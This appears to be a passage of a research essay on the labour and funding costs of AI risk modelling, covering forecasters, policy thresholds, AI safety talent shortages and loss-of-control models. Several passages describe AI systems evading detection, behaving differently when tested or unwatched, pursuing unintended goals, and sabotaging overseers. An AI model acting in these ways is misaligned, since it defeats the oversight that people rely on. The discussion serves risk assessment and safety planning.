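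The forecast about software tasks in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* had not been proved wrong by May, but AI systems had already made most of the progress expected for 2026, with more than seven months left. The record task length was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and METR's measurement of Anthropic's Mythos model doubled it before the survey closed. Superforecasters anticipated fast progress slightly better than experts did, with a median date of 2028 for eight-hour tasks, compared with 2030 for experts.

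People disagree about why forecasters keep misjudging AI progress. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, which followed conversations with people at the institute in 2026, gives one explanation, which is that forecasters usually begin with how often something happened in the past and make small adjustments. This works well for elections and wars but may work badly for AI, where people who relied on a big theory, such as the idea that more computing power reliably produces better models, have often come closer. Another explanation is that the misses share a single cause. If AI progressed faster than expected from 2022 to 2026, forecasts on every question about it would go wrong together, and forecasters might do better in future. It's hard to tell which explanation is right from one period of fast progress. Either way, a risk modeller should be cautious about a forecaster's estimate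 of when AI will reach a dangerous level of ability, and at least compare it with the trend.

Rare catastrophes pose a different problem, because forecasters get almost no feedback on them. Suppose two forecasters each judge 100 unrelated dangers for the coming year, and one gives every danger a 0.1% chance while the other gives each a 1% chance. The chance that none of the dangers occurs is 90% if the first forecaster is right and 37% if the second is. A year in which none occurs is therefore only about two and a half times as likely under the first forecaster's estimates, even though the two sets of estimates differ by a factor of ten. With a single danger, such as a loss of control, a year without the event provides almost no evidence about who is right.

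In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters who were most accurate on short-run questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of long-term risks to humanity than the others. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-run accuracy gives limited evidence about whose long-term estimates to believe.

Forecasters are most useful for the steps of a risk model whose outcomes can be checked soon and often. They could estimate how many criminal groups will use AI for phishing next year, check the answer, and improve. They can also question specialists well, as they did in SaferAI's Delphi study. For a step such as a deceptive AI system avoiding detection, they can ask a specialist to consider other possibilities and give a range, but their own estimate is not especially authoritative.

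They would need to learn how AI progress has differed from progress in other fields, and what the benchmarks do and don't measure. A good briefing can teach some of this, as Halstead and Righetti's did for computer worms. Human forecasters may also become less necessary. AI systems now roughly match superforecasters on ForecastBench (Forecasting Research Institute, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*), and professionals' small lead over bots in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) was not statistically significant.

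### Policy analysts

A risk model can estimate that a product will kill one person a year, but that doesn't settle whether the risk is acceptable. Policy analysts help governments decide how much risk people should have to tolerate and write rules that keep companies within that limit. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, aviation, food and medicines. In the four older industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, companies have to show that their products meet it, and outside inspectors check. AI developers mostly govern themselves, with loosely defined limits and no comparable inspections.

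Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours shows how analysts can arrive at a number. According to European guidance on aircraft design, serious accidents had happened about once in every million flight hours, and failures in aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators didn't want new aircraft to be worse than this, so they allowed one accident from system failures in every ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could each be catastrophic, and divided the limit equally among them, which allowed each failure once in a billion hours.

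The limit also determines how carefully manufacturers have to work. Wisakanto and colleagues mention aviation's "design assurance levels", which set stricter development requirements for software whose failure would do more damage. An engineer writing flight-control software doesn't have to debate what society will tolerate, because the rule has already turned that decision into a list of tasks.

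Much of this could carry over to AI. Analysts know how to compare a risk with a product's benefits, consult the people it affects and find out whether a company can evade a rule. They also have practical ways to compare very different dangers. The UK's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues use as an example, plots threats from pandemics to cyber attacks on one chart by likelihood and impact. A government could add AI risks to such a chart without waiting for precise probabilities.

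The aviation calculation itself would be difficult to copy. It started from an accident record, which AI doesn't have for its worst risks. It also used flight hours, which have no obvious equivalent for a model that millions of people use for different purposes, since an hour of helping with homework shouldn't count the same as an hour of designing a virus.

Dividing the allowance is harder still. Aviation regulators could divide theirs between 100 failures because the risks from separate failures roughly add up. The risks from separate AI models don't always add up this way. Suppose a government would tolerate $100 million a year in damage from AI-enabled fraud, and gives each of ten developers an allowance of $10 million. If nine build excellent safeguards, criminals can use the tenth model. Total damage may then depend almost entirely on the weakest safeguards, so an analyst would have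 to write a rule for the weakest developer instead of an average one. The analyst would need to know something about how easily criminals can switch between models, but not how the models work inside.

Different activities also have very different limits on acceptable risk. The engineer writing for MIRI estimates, very roughly, that a well-run refinery routinely accepts up to a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a single death from one source. NASA accepts up to a 1 in 270 chance of killing the crew on one mission. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the atomic bomb project if the chance of setting fire to the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. Astronauts knowingly accept the danger they face, but the rest of humanity had not agreed to the risk Compton was considering. A policy analyst could argue from this that AI limits should be far stricter when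 the harm would fall on people who never chose the risk. This argument is ethical and political, and machine-learning researchers have no special authority over it.

Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that these mature industries all combined probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They propose the same for AI, with developers building risk models, independent experts auditing them, and regulators comparing the results with limits set in advance. But to guarantee how an AI system will behave, researchers would need to verify how it works, and today's models are too opaque for that. An analyst can write a rule requiring such a guarantee, but alignment researchers would probably have to make it provable.

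Policy analysts who move into AI need to know what developers can measure, but they don't need to be able to train a model. Without that knowledge, they may set a limit that no test can check, or one that a company can satisfy with a single vague word. Finding these analysts may be the more serious constraint, since AI safety organisations report shortages of policy talent too.

### The use of imprecise estimates

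A sceptic could reasonably doubt that this work is worth doing. If actuaries have no claims data, engineers have no failure rates and forecasters have no feedback, the final number may be little more than a guess that looks precise. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to numbers, especially precise-looking ones, and they don't claim that quantitative estimates are more accurate than verbal ones.

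They reply that an imprecise estimate can still be useful for comparing scenarios, finding the step where a safeguard would help most, and deciding what to study next. These uses depend more on the structure of the estimate than on its precision. For example, two experts might estimate the yearly chance of an AI-enabled attack on a power grid, one at 0.1% and the other at 2%. If they break the attack into steps, they may discover that both think criminals have a 50% chance of adapting a model and a 20% chance of avoiding detection. They disagree only about the chance that an undetected attacker could then reach the grid's controls, which one puts at 1% and the other at 20%, so they know to ask a grid engineer.

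A single number can also hide disagreement. Two experts might both put the overall risk at 1%, even though one thinks attacks are common but nearly always fail and the other thinks they are rare but usually succeed. A government that listened to the first expert would spend on limiting the number of attackers, while one that listened to the second would spend on stronger defences.

SaferAI's Delphi study gives some evidence that risk modelling can show where better data is needed, even without an exact estimate of the damage. Its experts disagreed widely about the number of attackers, which suggests that better crime data would help there. An actuary or a forecaster could have run most of the exercise.

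The sceptic is still right about the final figure if someone treats it as precise enough to approve a release. The reply is also weaker when every expert shares a mistaken assumption, because there is then no disagreement to expose. The forecasts of AI progress show how easily this can happen. Finding the disputed step helps only if someone can investigate it. For an attack on a power grid, that person may be an engineer at an electricity company. The team has to ask a machine-learning researcher, however, whether a model would behave differently if it detected that nobody was watching.

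## Which kinds of talent AI safety lacks

AI safety employers see plenty of junior researchers but too few senior ones, and they also struggle to find managers, operations staff and grantmakers. This complicates the argument that risk modelling takes little away from alignment research, which assumes that machine-learning researchers are the people alignment can least spare. A junior machine-learning researcher who moves into risk modelling may be almost no loss to alignment research. An experienced engineer who has never trained a model could be a bigger loss than the argument implies, because alignment organisations are short of people who can run a team.

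### What employers report

MATS, a fellowship that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, has published one of the more detailed accounts of the talent AI safety lacks. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for the programme. MATS used its own knowledge of the field to choose the organisations, which included AI companies, non-profits, think tanks, funders and government bodies. Most of the interviews were about technical work, so the findings on governance are weaker. MATS calls the whole exercise a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study.

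The technical organisations mostly lacked senior people who could supervise others. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls, so an organisation with money to spend may still be unable to grow. It then becomes extremely selective and hires people who need almost no supervision. Managers told Teichman that the best evidence about a candidate was having worked with them, or a recommendation from a colleague they trusted. A few larger organisations had the capacity to take on more people, but internal limits on headcount stopped them.

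Training programmes are producing new researchers quickly. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Zurek reports that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows should finish research programmes in 2026, and that many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

Both figures overstate the number of juniors. Some people attend several programmes. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers more than 600 alumni, including 13 who went directly between MATS and SPAR, another research programme, and 13 who did the same between the governance fellowships at GovAI and ERA. People also apply to several programmes. Someone who applied to ten, each with a 3% acceptance rate, would have a 26% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent.

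The applicant figures in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* are more useful because they cover a single round and count each person once. For summer 2026, 2,203 people applied and 804 went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, of whom 126 received offers and the other third went on a waiting list. MATS has about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows, which gives some idea of how much senior time this kind of training takes.

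80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), which covers 38 leaders of organisations working on advanced AI, gives a different list of shortages. The leaders had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Machine-learning researchers are not on the list, but that is weak evidence, because 80,000 Hours published the results as a short newsletter for job hunters and didn't say how many leaders gave each answer.

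BlueDot, a training organisation, spoke to hiring managers in technical research, policy and communications for *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*. The managers struggled most to find people who could lead work independently and who cared about AI risk. They didn't insist on years in AI safety, and would accept a strong record on similar projects elsewhere. BlueDot concludes that context is the main thing capable outsiders lack, and recommends its own free course as the remedy, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But its finding about independence matches what Teichman heard.

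### Junior researchers, engineers and senior researchers

"Machine-learning talent" covers at least three groups, and their values in the cost formula differ a lot.

Junior researchers are the group that organisations can't absorb, though some are still in demand. According to MATS, technical teams want people who can run experiments quickly within an existing research agenda and with little help. A three-month fellowship is often too short to show who can do this. Excellent juniors may therefore be scarce despite the overall surplus.

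It is hard to know how many of them would otherwise have done alignment research. Zurek cites a MATS figure that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety. A later MATS survey also found most respondents at AI safety organisations, but MATS warns that the sample is strongly biased towards alumni still engaged with the field. MATS is also one of the most prestigious programmes, and the share who end up in alignment must be much lower among people whom every programme rejected.

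Engineers are the group companies compete for. At the AI companies in Teichman's interviews, researchers try out new safety ideas and engineers build them into products. For example, the engineers must make a model less likely to give harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions. This work requires years of industry experience, and the companies usually fill these jobs from their own engineering staff.

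Zurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) counts the skills attached to AI safety and security jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board from March 2023 to March 2026. Of 645 posts at AI companies, 49% called for information security, 39% for software engineering and 37% for research. These figures show which skills employers were looking for but don't show which ones they failed to find. They also leave out jobs that employers never advertised, which probably include many senior ones.

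Pay and hiring times are better signs of a shortage. TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* quotes recruiters and technology executives who say that AI and machine learning salaries have risen 35–45% in two years, and that jobs which once took two or three months to fill now take four to six months or longer. They say safety researchers and engineers who build large models are among the most sought-after staff. Some of these people make a living from recruitment. Their figures also cover AI jobs in general, so the market for alignment researchers could look quite different.

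An engineer's diversion share, d, depends on the job they would otherwise have. Many would be building commercial products, so alignment loses nothing. If they would have worked on safety at a large AI company, the company could fill the post from another team. BlueDot notes that small non-profits can't match big technology companies on pay, so they would find the post harder to fill, and it might stay empty.

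Senior researchers choose what to study and supervise the people who study it. MATS calls the central skill "research taste", which means spotting promising directions, keeping projects to a sensible size and setting priorities without constant guidance. It may be the hardest skill to teach. OpenAI seems to want something similar. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems*, the company advertised a job paying $295,000 to $445,000 for a safety researcher to study AI systems that help improve themselves, and said being "tasteful and strategic" was especially important.

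Even high pay doesn't always attract enough people. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, told Business Insider that her organisation could raise the money it needed but couldn't find the people, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview. METR had 35 staff, wanted many times that number, and was offering up to $503,000 a year. However, METR mainly evaluates models, so its trouble hiring is evidence of a shortage in work very close to risk modelling, and only indirect evidence of a shortage in alignment.

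The table applies the earlier formula, d = p × (1 − r), to the three groups, where p is the chance that someone would otherwise do alignment research and r is the share of the work that a replacement would do. The values are invented, but their order follows what employers report.

| Worker | p | r | d | v | Cost of one person-year (d × v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researcher | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
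| Engineer | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.28 |
| Senior researcher | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.81 | 2 | 1.62 |

Juniors have a high r because others are waiting to take their places. With these figures, alignment research loses about 65 times as much when a senior researcher does risk modelling as when a junior does. The earlier team, with four ordinary machine-learning researchers, takes 4.58 researcher-years from alignment research. That would fall to 1.08 if those four were juniors and rise to 7.46 if they were senior.

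The low figure for the junior omits supervision, which juniors need in risk modelling too. If a senior alignment researcher spent a tenth of a year supervising one, alignment would lose 0.162 researcher-years, more than six times what it loses from the junior's own work. The saving is real only if someone outside alignment, such as an experienced risk analyst, can do most of the supervising.

Recruiting juniors into risk modelling can also leave alignment with fewer senior researchers in the 2030s, when some of today's juniors will have reached that level. If programmes have a fixed number of places and someone equally good takes the one that a risk modeller gives up, the number of future senior researchers hardly changes. But a risk-modelling team that recruits the most impressive fellows may be taking the people who would have developed research taste. Neither the team nor the alignment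 organisations would know at the time, since three months is often too short to identify those people.

### Managers, operations staff and grantmakers

The shortage of managers is a problem for the argument's second premise, that outsiders would otherwise have contributed little to alignment. *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (80,000 Hours, 2026), based largely on a conversation with Ryan Kidd of MATS, calls research management a "substantial bottleneck". People who want to work on AI safety generally prefer doing research to managing it. But a good research manager often doesn't have to be a great researcher, and 80,000 Hours suggests that project managers, people managers and executive coaches could do the job well. Anyone who has managed and expanded a team of more than 30 people could be valuable at a leading organisation, even without much direct experience of AI.

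Some outsiders who move into AI risk, such as the engineer Simon Mylius, have led teams before. The earlier calculation gave outside professionals a v of 0.2 because most would make poor alignment researchers, but some might make good managers of alignment researchers. Suppose a manager would free up a fifth of the time of four senior researchers, each with a v of 2, which is worth 1.6 researcher-years a year. If an engineer had a one in four chance of taking such a job, and nobody else would have filled it, alignment would lose 0.4 researcher-years for each year the engineer spent on risk modelling. That is 40 times the figure for an outside professional in the first table.

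One in four is probably too high for most engineers. Zurek describes moving from business to a senior operations post in AI safety as extremely hard, because organisations want people who are both experienced and committed to the mission, but mostly find junior people who are committed and senior people who aren't. The original figure still looks reasonable for an actuary with no management experience. Only 43 of the 3,654 jobs in Zurek's count of postings called for finance skills and 83 for data skills, so such a person isn't turning down many alternatives in AI safety.

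AI safety also lacks some kinds of operations staff, which bears on the third premise, that risk modelling uses nothing else alignment research is short of. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek separates operations jobs such as finance and legal work, which outsiders can usually do, from jobs such as programme management, which tend to require knowledge of the field. A job of the second kind can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the organisation's expectations. Heads of operations and chiefs of staff seem especially hard to find, and an organisation without one may be unable to hire more researchers. A new risk-modelling non-profit would compete for these people even if all its modellers were actuaries. A team inside an insurer or a government department could use the operations staff already there.

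Grantmakers are even scarcer. Zurek cites an estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide make AI safety grants, together distributing hundreds of millions of dollars a year. They are so busy that they leave promising opportunities unfunded. If the total were $300 million, each grantmaker would handle $5 million to $10 million a year, so in the two weeks they might spend assessing a risk-modelling proposal, they could have made roughly $200,000 to $400,000 in other grants. Only part of that money would have gone to alignment, and some of the grants would be delayed rather than lost. This opportunity cost would be the same whoever did the modelling, and it would be proportionally largest for small grants.

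Foundations face a similar opportunity cost when hiring. One grantmaker told Zurek that moving an effective senior person from AI safety work into grantmaking usually gives up too much, which is partly why foundations hire junior people and give them time to learn. The grantmaker had also started young, so this may be partly a defence of their own career. But the same reasoning favours staffing risk modelling with people who are less needed in alignment research.

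The shortage of policy staff matters less for alignment than it seems. Teichman's interviewees complained that many technically strong candidates for governance jobs don't know how government works, including which agencies exist and how regulators make rules. Much of this is hard to learn from books. The leaders in the 80,000 Hours survey thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty, so the shortage may be fairly easy to fix. If a risk-modelling team hires an analyst from an AI governance organisation, it takes a worker from AI governance rather than from alignment research. If it hires an official from an aviation regulator, the supply of people who know both policy and AI may grow.

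People who already combine technical and policy skills are a harder case because they could also be useful to an alignment team. Zurek reports high demand for them, but bases this on unpublished data and found very little recent public information about what governance organisations need.

### High standards or a real shortage

An employer that can't fill a post may have too few good candidates, or it may be asking for too much. Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, even though some receive thousands of applications. She also points out that the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well, so programmes that reject nearly everyone must be turning away some people who would have done good work.

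Whether hiring standards are sensible makes little difference to what alignment loses to risk modelling, because the formula depends on what an organisation would actually do. If a lab would leave a senior post empty for a year rather than accept someone slightly worse, r is zero for that year, even if the lab is being foolish. For the same reason, p is close to zero for a talented junior whom every alignment organisation has rejected, and alignment loses almost nothing if that junior becomes a risk modeller. If employers relaxed their standards, alignment would lose less when a senior left for risk modelling and more when a junior went into it instead of alignment.

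The reports of a senior shortage are also less independent than they look. Kidd was the main source for the 80,000 Hours article on overlooked roles and advised on Teichman's interviews. Zurek, who had been in the field for only four months, acknowledges relying heavily on Kidd and MATS for everything except grantmaking. BlueDot is the best separate check because it held its own conversations, though it spoke to few organisations and may have reached some of the same ones. But MATS's central finding, that organisations can't absorb the new researchers they already have, is more believable because MATS trains new researchers and depends on donations, so it had little to gain by reporting this.

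LinkedIn reported that vacancies related to AI safety rose 91% in twelve months, according to InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026). Alignment could account for a large or a tiny part of that growth, because the category includes policy and compliance jobs as well as technical research. One of the examples is an analyst at Anthropic who works partly on child protection. It would be more useful to know how long alignment posts stay empty, how many offers candidates refuse, and how well people hired below the usual standard perform.

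New programmes may also change the supply of senior people. The *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (cleverhack, 2026) lists an Anthropic residency of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders, and a paid fellowship for senior security professionals. If the residency produces people who can supervise alignment research, labs can more easily replace a senior researcher who leaves for risk modelling. The security fellowship could make risk modelling projects easier to staff, since its graduates would know both cyber attacks and AI, but other AI safety employers will want them too.

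## Where risk modelling still uses machine-learning researchers

A risk-modelling team with no machine-learning researchers can still depend on them. The cybersecurity experts who worked with SaferAI based their estimates on benchmark scores, and somebody had to write the benchmark tasks, run AI systems on them and check the results. If those people would otherwise have done alignment research, risk modelling uses an input that alignment is short of, and the argument's third premise fails. Expert panels and budgets raise the same problem.

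### Shared evidence and joint costs

The benchmarks a risk modeller wants usually exist already. Researchers at Stanford University built Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's cyber model, as a general test of hacking skill. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the team wanted benchmarks that other researchers had validated and that current AI systems had not yet mastered. Because the team chose from existing benchmarks, the choice took no time from the people who had built them.

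Measuring what AI systems can do on their own is harder to separate from risk modelling, because one organisation may do both. METR measures autonomous capability, studies whether AI systems can evade monitoring, and publishes risk assessments, all of which it describes as part of tracking the risk of loss of control. Its applicants may face a coding test and technical interviews, so at least some of its staff must have skills an alignment team could use. It would be hard to say how many of their hours count as risk modelling.

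When one piece of work serves several users, accountants call its cost a joint cost, and any division of it between the users is partly arbitrary. An opportunity cost calculation avoids most of this difficulty by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the risk model. If researchers would have produced the evidence anyway, the opportunity cost of risk modelling includes only the extra work they do for it.

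Suppose a benchmark takes 4 researcher-years to build, and risk modellers then ask its builders to spend another 0.3 timing human experts on its tasks (these figures are invented). Risk modelling accounts for 0.3 researcher-years if the benchmark would have been built anyway, and 4.3 if it would not. If there was an 80% chance that someone would have built it anyway, the expected figure is 0.3 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.1 researcher-years. Alignment research loses less than this if some of the builders would never have worked on alignment.

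Suppose an AI developer and a group of risk modellers would each have paid for the benchmark even without the other. Under this rule, none of the 4 researcher-years that went into it count against either of them. A funder who stopped paying for risk modelling would indeed save nothing on the benchmark, because only stopping both uses would save the 4 years. The rule therefore works for deciding whether to fund one more risk model, but not for working out how much the whole field of AI risk assessment takes from alignment research.

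Uplift trials are more likely to exist because of risk assessment. In a 2026 randomised trial by Hong and others, 153 novices worked in a biology laboratory, some with help from AI and some without. Alignment researchers have little use for the results of such trials, since they concern what people can do with an AI system, not what the system tends to do. So most of the work on these trials should probably be counted as risk modelling. But most of that work is teaching, supervising and assessing participants in the laboratory, which takes biologists and statisticians. Machine-learning researchers may do little more than choose the AI systems and set up access to them.

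For misuse risks, then, the evidence that takes the most machine-learning labour mostly exists for other reasons, and the evidence made specially for risk models takes less. This may change. SaferAI's researchers say that relying on two cybersecurity benchmarks is probably the main limitation of their approach. Some experts told them that a benchmark task had little to do with the attack step they were supposed to estimate from it. SaferAI is now adding other evidence, including transcripts of what AI systems do and cyber ranges (simulated networks in which an AI system can attempt a longer attack). If evaluators have to run new tests in a form that only a risk model needs, their time should count as labour spent on risk modelling.

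### What a loss-of-control model has to estimate

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces disagreement about loss of control to disagreements about AI systems' future capabilities, their propensities and how people will deploy them. A propensity is a tendency to behave in a certain way when able to. A very simple model could put these together as

The annual chance of losing control is the chance that a system is capable of it, multiplied by the chance that it tries, the chance that safeguards fail, and the chance that people can't regain control.

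With invented values of 50%, 10%, 20% and 10%, the answer is one in 1,000. Now suppose one expert puts the chance that a capable system would try at 0.1% and another puts it at 50%. Their answers are one in 100,000 and one in 200, a factor of 500 apart. If emergency planners' estimates for the last step ranged from 5% to 20%, the answer would change only by a factor of four. An excellent emergency planner could therefore do little to improve this model until someone had narrowed the estimate of whether a capable system would try.

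Some parts of risk modelling require knowledge of alignment that few actuaries have. One is assessing propensities, which *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes as studying how often, and why, AI systems use their abilities to undermine control against their developers' wishes. Another is quantifying how likely each of the most promising control strategies is to succeed, which the paper recommends attempting.

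This knowledge is still needed after a model has been tested. Say there is a 10% chance that a new model would undermine oversight if it could, and the developer's test finds nothing wrong. If the test catches nine in ten such models and always passes harmless ones, the chance falls to about 1%. But if these models can often tell when they are being tested, and the test catches only three in ten, the chance is still about 7%. How much a clean result lowers the risk depends on the catch rate, which an outsider who sees only the test report has no way to estimate.

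Cyber and biological models can rely on specialists from other fields because a person usually makes the important decisions. Criminologists and security experts know something about what criminals want, and biologists know where a novice is likely to fail in the laboratory. SaferAI's experts also imagined criminals with full access to an AI system, so nobody had to estimate how often it would refuse to help. A misuse model that counted those refusals as lowering the risk would need someone who knew how easily attackers get round them, probably a machine-learning researcher.

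*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) illustrates the work involved in measuring these behaviours. The researchers gave AI systems a score meant to predict loss of control, then tested 13 of them in contained simulations. Each system faced five scenarios in every area of risk, and each scenario had 20 versions that differed only in surface details, for a total of 1,300 cases per area. The researchers then compared each system's failure rate with its score. The comparison uses 65 points per area, but these come from only 13 systems, so it is a weaker test than 65 separate systems would be. Because nobody can safely observe a real loss of control, even a perfect correlation would show only that the score predicts failures in simulations.

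An experiment like this is also useful to alignment researchers, who want to know when models misbehave. If they would have run it anyway, the joint-cost rule applies and the risk model takes little extra research time. It takes more when a modeller needs to know a propensity that no alignment researcher was planning to measure.

### Who writes loss-of-control models

The people who wrote the published models have more varied backgrounds than the models' contents might suggest. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews the main accounts of how loss of control could happen. Their authors include the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and Ajeya Cotra, who then worked for a philanthropic funder. Cotra's 2022 account argues that current training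 techniques inadvertently lead to misalignment, so she needed to understand training even though she worked for a funder. An author's profession therefore doesn't reliably show what they needed to know.

Policy and security specialists write about loss of control too. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes monitoring it with "indications and warning", a method from the intelligence community in which analysts watch for signs that a threat is developing. Tkeshelashvili works on AI security policy at the Institute for Security and Technology, and Verma is a cybersecurity professional. Intelligence analysts could do much of the watching, but they would have to know which signs matter. For example, they would have to tell whether a strange output is an early attempt to avoid oversight or an ordinary mistake.

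*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses the safety-engineering method that Simon Mylius applied to frontier AI. In one of its failure scenarios, people believe they have trained a system to pursue a goal, X, but the training reward specifies a slightly different goal, X′. Tests don't distinguish the two, so the mistake appears only in use. In another, the trained system has a goal of its own but looks harmless in every test. Alignment researchers call these problems outer and inner misalignment. A safety engineer can find where each would enter the method's diagram of the system, but needs an alignment researcher to judge how likely it is.

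The essay *Engineering a Safer World* is a first-hand account by someone who modelled loss of control at the AI Security Institute in 2024. The team started some of this work from a general diagram in a textbook by Nancy Leveson, a safety expert at MIT. The diagram shows layers of oversight, from the people operating a system up to company leaders and governments. At each layer, someone has to sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and be able to act. The table gives examples based on the essay, and its last column is inferred.

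| Layer | Question for the modeller | Who could help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The AI agent | Would it act on a goal its developer didn't intend? | Alignment researchers |
| Monitoring | Would anyone notice false logs, or a copy of the agent running elsewhere? | Security specialists, with help from AI researchers |
| Company leadership | Would managers stop a bad deployment? | Experts on safety in organisations |
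| Regulators | Do they have enough staff to see a problem coming? | Policy analysts |

Only the top row is clearly work for alignment researchers, which may be why the AI Security Institute's vacancy for modelling AI agents doesn't require hands-on work with language models. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) supports a broad approach, arguing that people can lose control through disruption even if no AI system gains it. The lower rows would matter most in that case.

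But the layers aren't independent. The essay points out that a capable agent can act back on the people and systems overseeing it, for example by sabotaging research or influencing politics. A policy analyst estimating how quickly a regulator would respond therefore has to consider what the agent might be doing to the regulator. Recovery also depends on technical work. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, traditional defences such as firewalls may be insufficient, and containing an incident requires advances in technical AI safety.

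Murray and colleagues intended their six-step method to cover loss of control as well as misuse, but they tried it on cyber attacks. SaferAI's researchers said in a discussion below their post that they were taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control. A qualitative model may need only occasional advice from alignment researchers. Under the invented values used earlier for senior researchers, two days of advice a month would take about 0.18 researcher-years from alignment each year. Estimating the numbers properly could require experiments, which need people working on them full-time.

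Demand for these models is likely to grow. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) notes that loss of control now appears in a California law, a US Senate bill, the EU's Code of Practice and some developers' safety policies.

### The time of expert panels

The largest recent expert panel on AI risk required very little time from each participant. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study with 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. Participants judged how severe 24 kinds of AI risk could become over five years, who was most vulnerable to them and who was responsible for addressing them. Of the participants, 214 completed all three rounds.

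Of the 227 experts whose type of employer the study lists, only 9 worked at frontier AI companies, while 102 were at universities, 54 at other research organisations and 12 in government. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, also mentions risk practitioners from financial services and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes.

Still, 125 of the 272 said they had expertise in AI systems that pursue their own goals in conflict with human ones. Some of them must be alignment researchers, but many may not be, because two years in a relevant policy or governance job was enough to qualify for the panel.

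The study's description of its methods doesn't include how many hours it asked each expert to spend. Assuming each of the 272 experts spent three hours on it in total, the panel took 816 hours, less than half of one person's working year. The 125 people with expertise in misaligned goals would account for 375 of those hours, about a fifth of a working year.

Three hours per expert seems plausible. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, an average of 8.4 each. If they answered every question about those risks, the first round required about 250 answers, which would take roughly an hour and a half at 20 seconds each. Later rounds began with each person's earlier answers filled in. Anyone who wrote careful explanations would have taken longer, but even at ten hours each, the whole panel would have used only about a year and a half of one person's working time.

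SaferAI's Delphi study asked each expert for up to a month of part-time work. Saeri and colleagues could recruit 30 times as many experts because they asked each one for much less. Their results were also simpler, giving probabilities but not the steps that lead from a system to a harm. Their experts disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about risks with a track record, such as cybercrime. In the written comments, some thought misaligned goals were implausible in current systems, while others thought such goals could quickly lead to catastrophe. A second group of 272 experts would probably have disagreed in the same way.

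Running a panel takes even less from alignment research than sitting on one, since three of the five people in the core research team belonged to a university psychology department. However, the burden on the best-known experts could be heavier than these averages. Many of the study's authors also took part as experts, and three of the authors, Malcolm Murray, Simon Mylius and Tkeshelashvili, have each worked on other models of AI risk. Someone invited to every new study could lose several weeks a year.

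### Earmarked and general funding

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia, a commercial bank, funded the 272-expert study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the results. The bank presumably wanted to know about AI risks and would not otherwise have spent the money on interpretability research, so alignment research lost little or no funding.

SaferAI's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks has similar funding, through a contract the European Commission put out to tender for assessing those risks in general-purpose AI. SaferAI builds the risk models, monitors new AI systems and briefs the AI Office, while other members of a consortium do the rest. If nobody had bid, the Commission might have advertised the contract again or spent the money on another part of enforcement, but an alignment lab seems unlikely to have received it.

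Philanthropic grants are different because the same funder may support both fields. If the donors behind the earlier team's $2 million budget would otherwise have given half of it to alignment, alignment loses 2.5 researcher-years at $400,000 per researcher-year. If a government contract covers 90% of the budget and the same donors pay the remaining $200,000, half of which would have gone to alignment, the loss is only 0.25 researcher-years. A grant also takes up some of AI safety grantmakers' scarce time, which a public tender doesn't.

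A contract can still lead to later requests for general funding. SaferAI wants the scientist it hires for the Commission's project to help shape its research beyond the tender, and that research will need other funding. But the contract could also free up donor money for alignment if it covers rent and salaries that donors would otherwise have paid for.

Alignment can lose people even when the money for risk modelling is earmarked, because a machine-learning researcher can take a job that the Commission's funding created. A generous contract could draw more of them away by paying more than alignment non-profits can. SaferAI's salaries are low enough that this is unlikely, but a developer that had to build risk models to comply with the Code could pay much more.

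### Evaluations that a risk model could redirect

Risk modelling might also save researchers' time. Murray and colleagues hope evaluators will use their results to see which new benchmarks would most reduce uncertainty in a risk estimate. An evaluator could then drop a test that would barely change the estimate.

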